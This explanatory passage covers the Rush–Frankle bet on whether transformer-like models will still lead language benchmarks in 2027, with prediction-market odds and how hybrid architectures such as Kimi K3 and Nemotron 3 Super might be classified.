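Rush made the bet with Jonathan Frankle, then a professor at Harvard. Frankle bet that on January 1, 2027, a "Transformer-like model" would still hold "the state-of-the-art position" on most benchmarks for language tasks, and Rush bet that it would not. The quoted wording is from the proposition as given in *Is attention all you need?*, a Manifold prediction market on the outcome. As of early December 2026, the bet had not yet come due.

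Rush took the bet because S4 was doing well on several tasks, and out of optimism that a small academic lab could find something radically new. By October 2022 Rush already expected to lose, because of the cost of large training runs and the hardware loop. Forecasters also favored Frankle. In undated snapshots, the proposition stood at 64 percent on Manifold, while 16 forecasters on Metaculus (2024) gave a similar one 90 percent. The Metaculus question is about "transformer models" rather than "transformer-like" ones, which should if anything make a yes less likely, so the wording does not explain the higher figure.

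The proposition does not define "Transformer-like". A Manifold user who asked Rush about mixtures of experts reported that they count as transformers if the experts do. Hybrids are harder to classify, and other prediction markets use conflicting rules:

- One Manifold market says that hybrids of transformers and state-space models do not count as a loss of dominance for transformers.
- Manifold's *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?* treats a significant fusion of a transformer with other components as a different architecture.
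- Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* requires attention to do most of the mixing between tokens, but includes linear attention.

Kimi K3 would count as a transformer under the first rule and as a different architecture under the second. It would probably count as a transformer under the third, because KDA is a form of linear attention. If the third rule counted only softmax attention, K3 would not qualify, since only 24 of its 93 layers use it.

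The missing disclosures make the bet even harder to judge, because closed models have led many of the benchmarks. Manifold's market *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027*, on whether that model will be transformer-like, will not resolve until the model's architecture is public. The version of the Rush-Frankle proposition that Manifold quotes has no such provision.

Frankle will probably win anyway, because a model that keeps attention for exact lookup is transformer-like in the ordinary sense of the term, and no known model without attention leads the main language benchmarks. Rush could win only if one of the leading closed models turned out to be mostly recurrent and Frankle agreed that this made it not a transformer. Rush's interest in S4 was still well founded, since Mamba-2, which grew out of the same research, accounts for 40 of the 48 token-mixing layers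 in Nemotron 3 Super.
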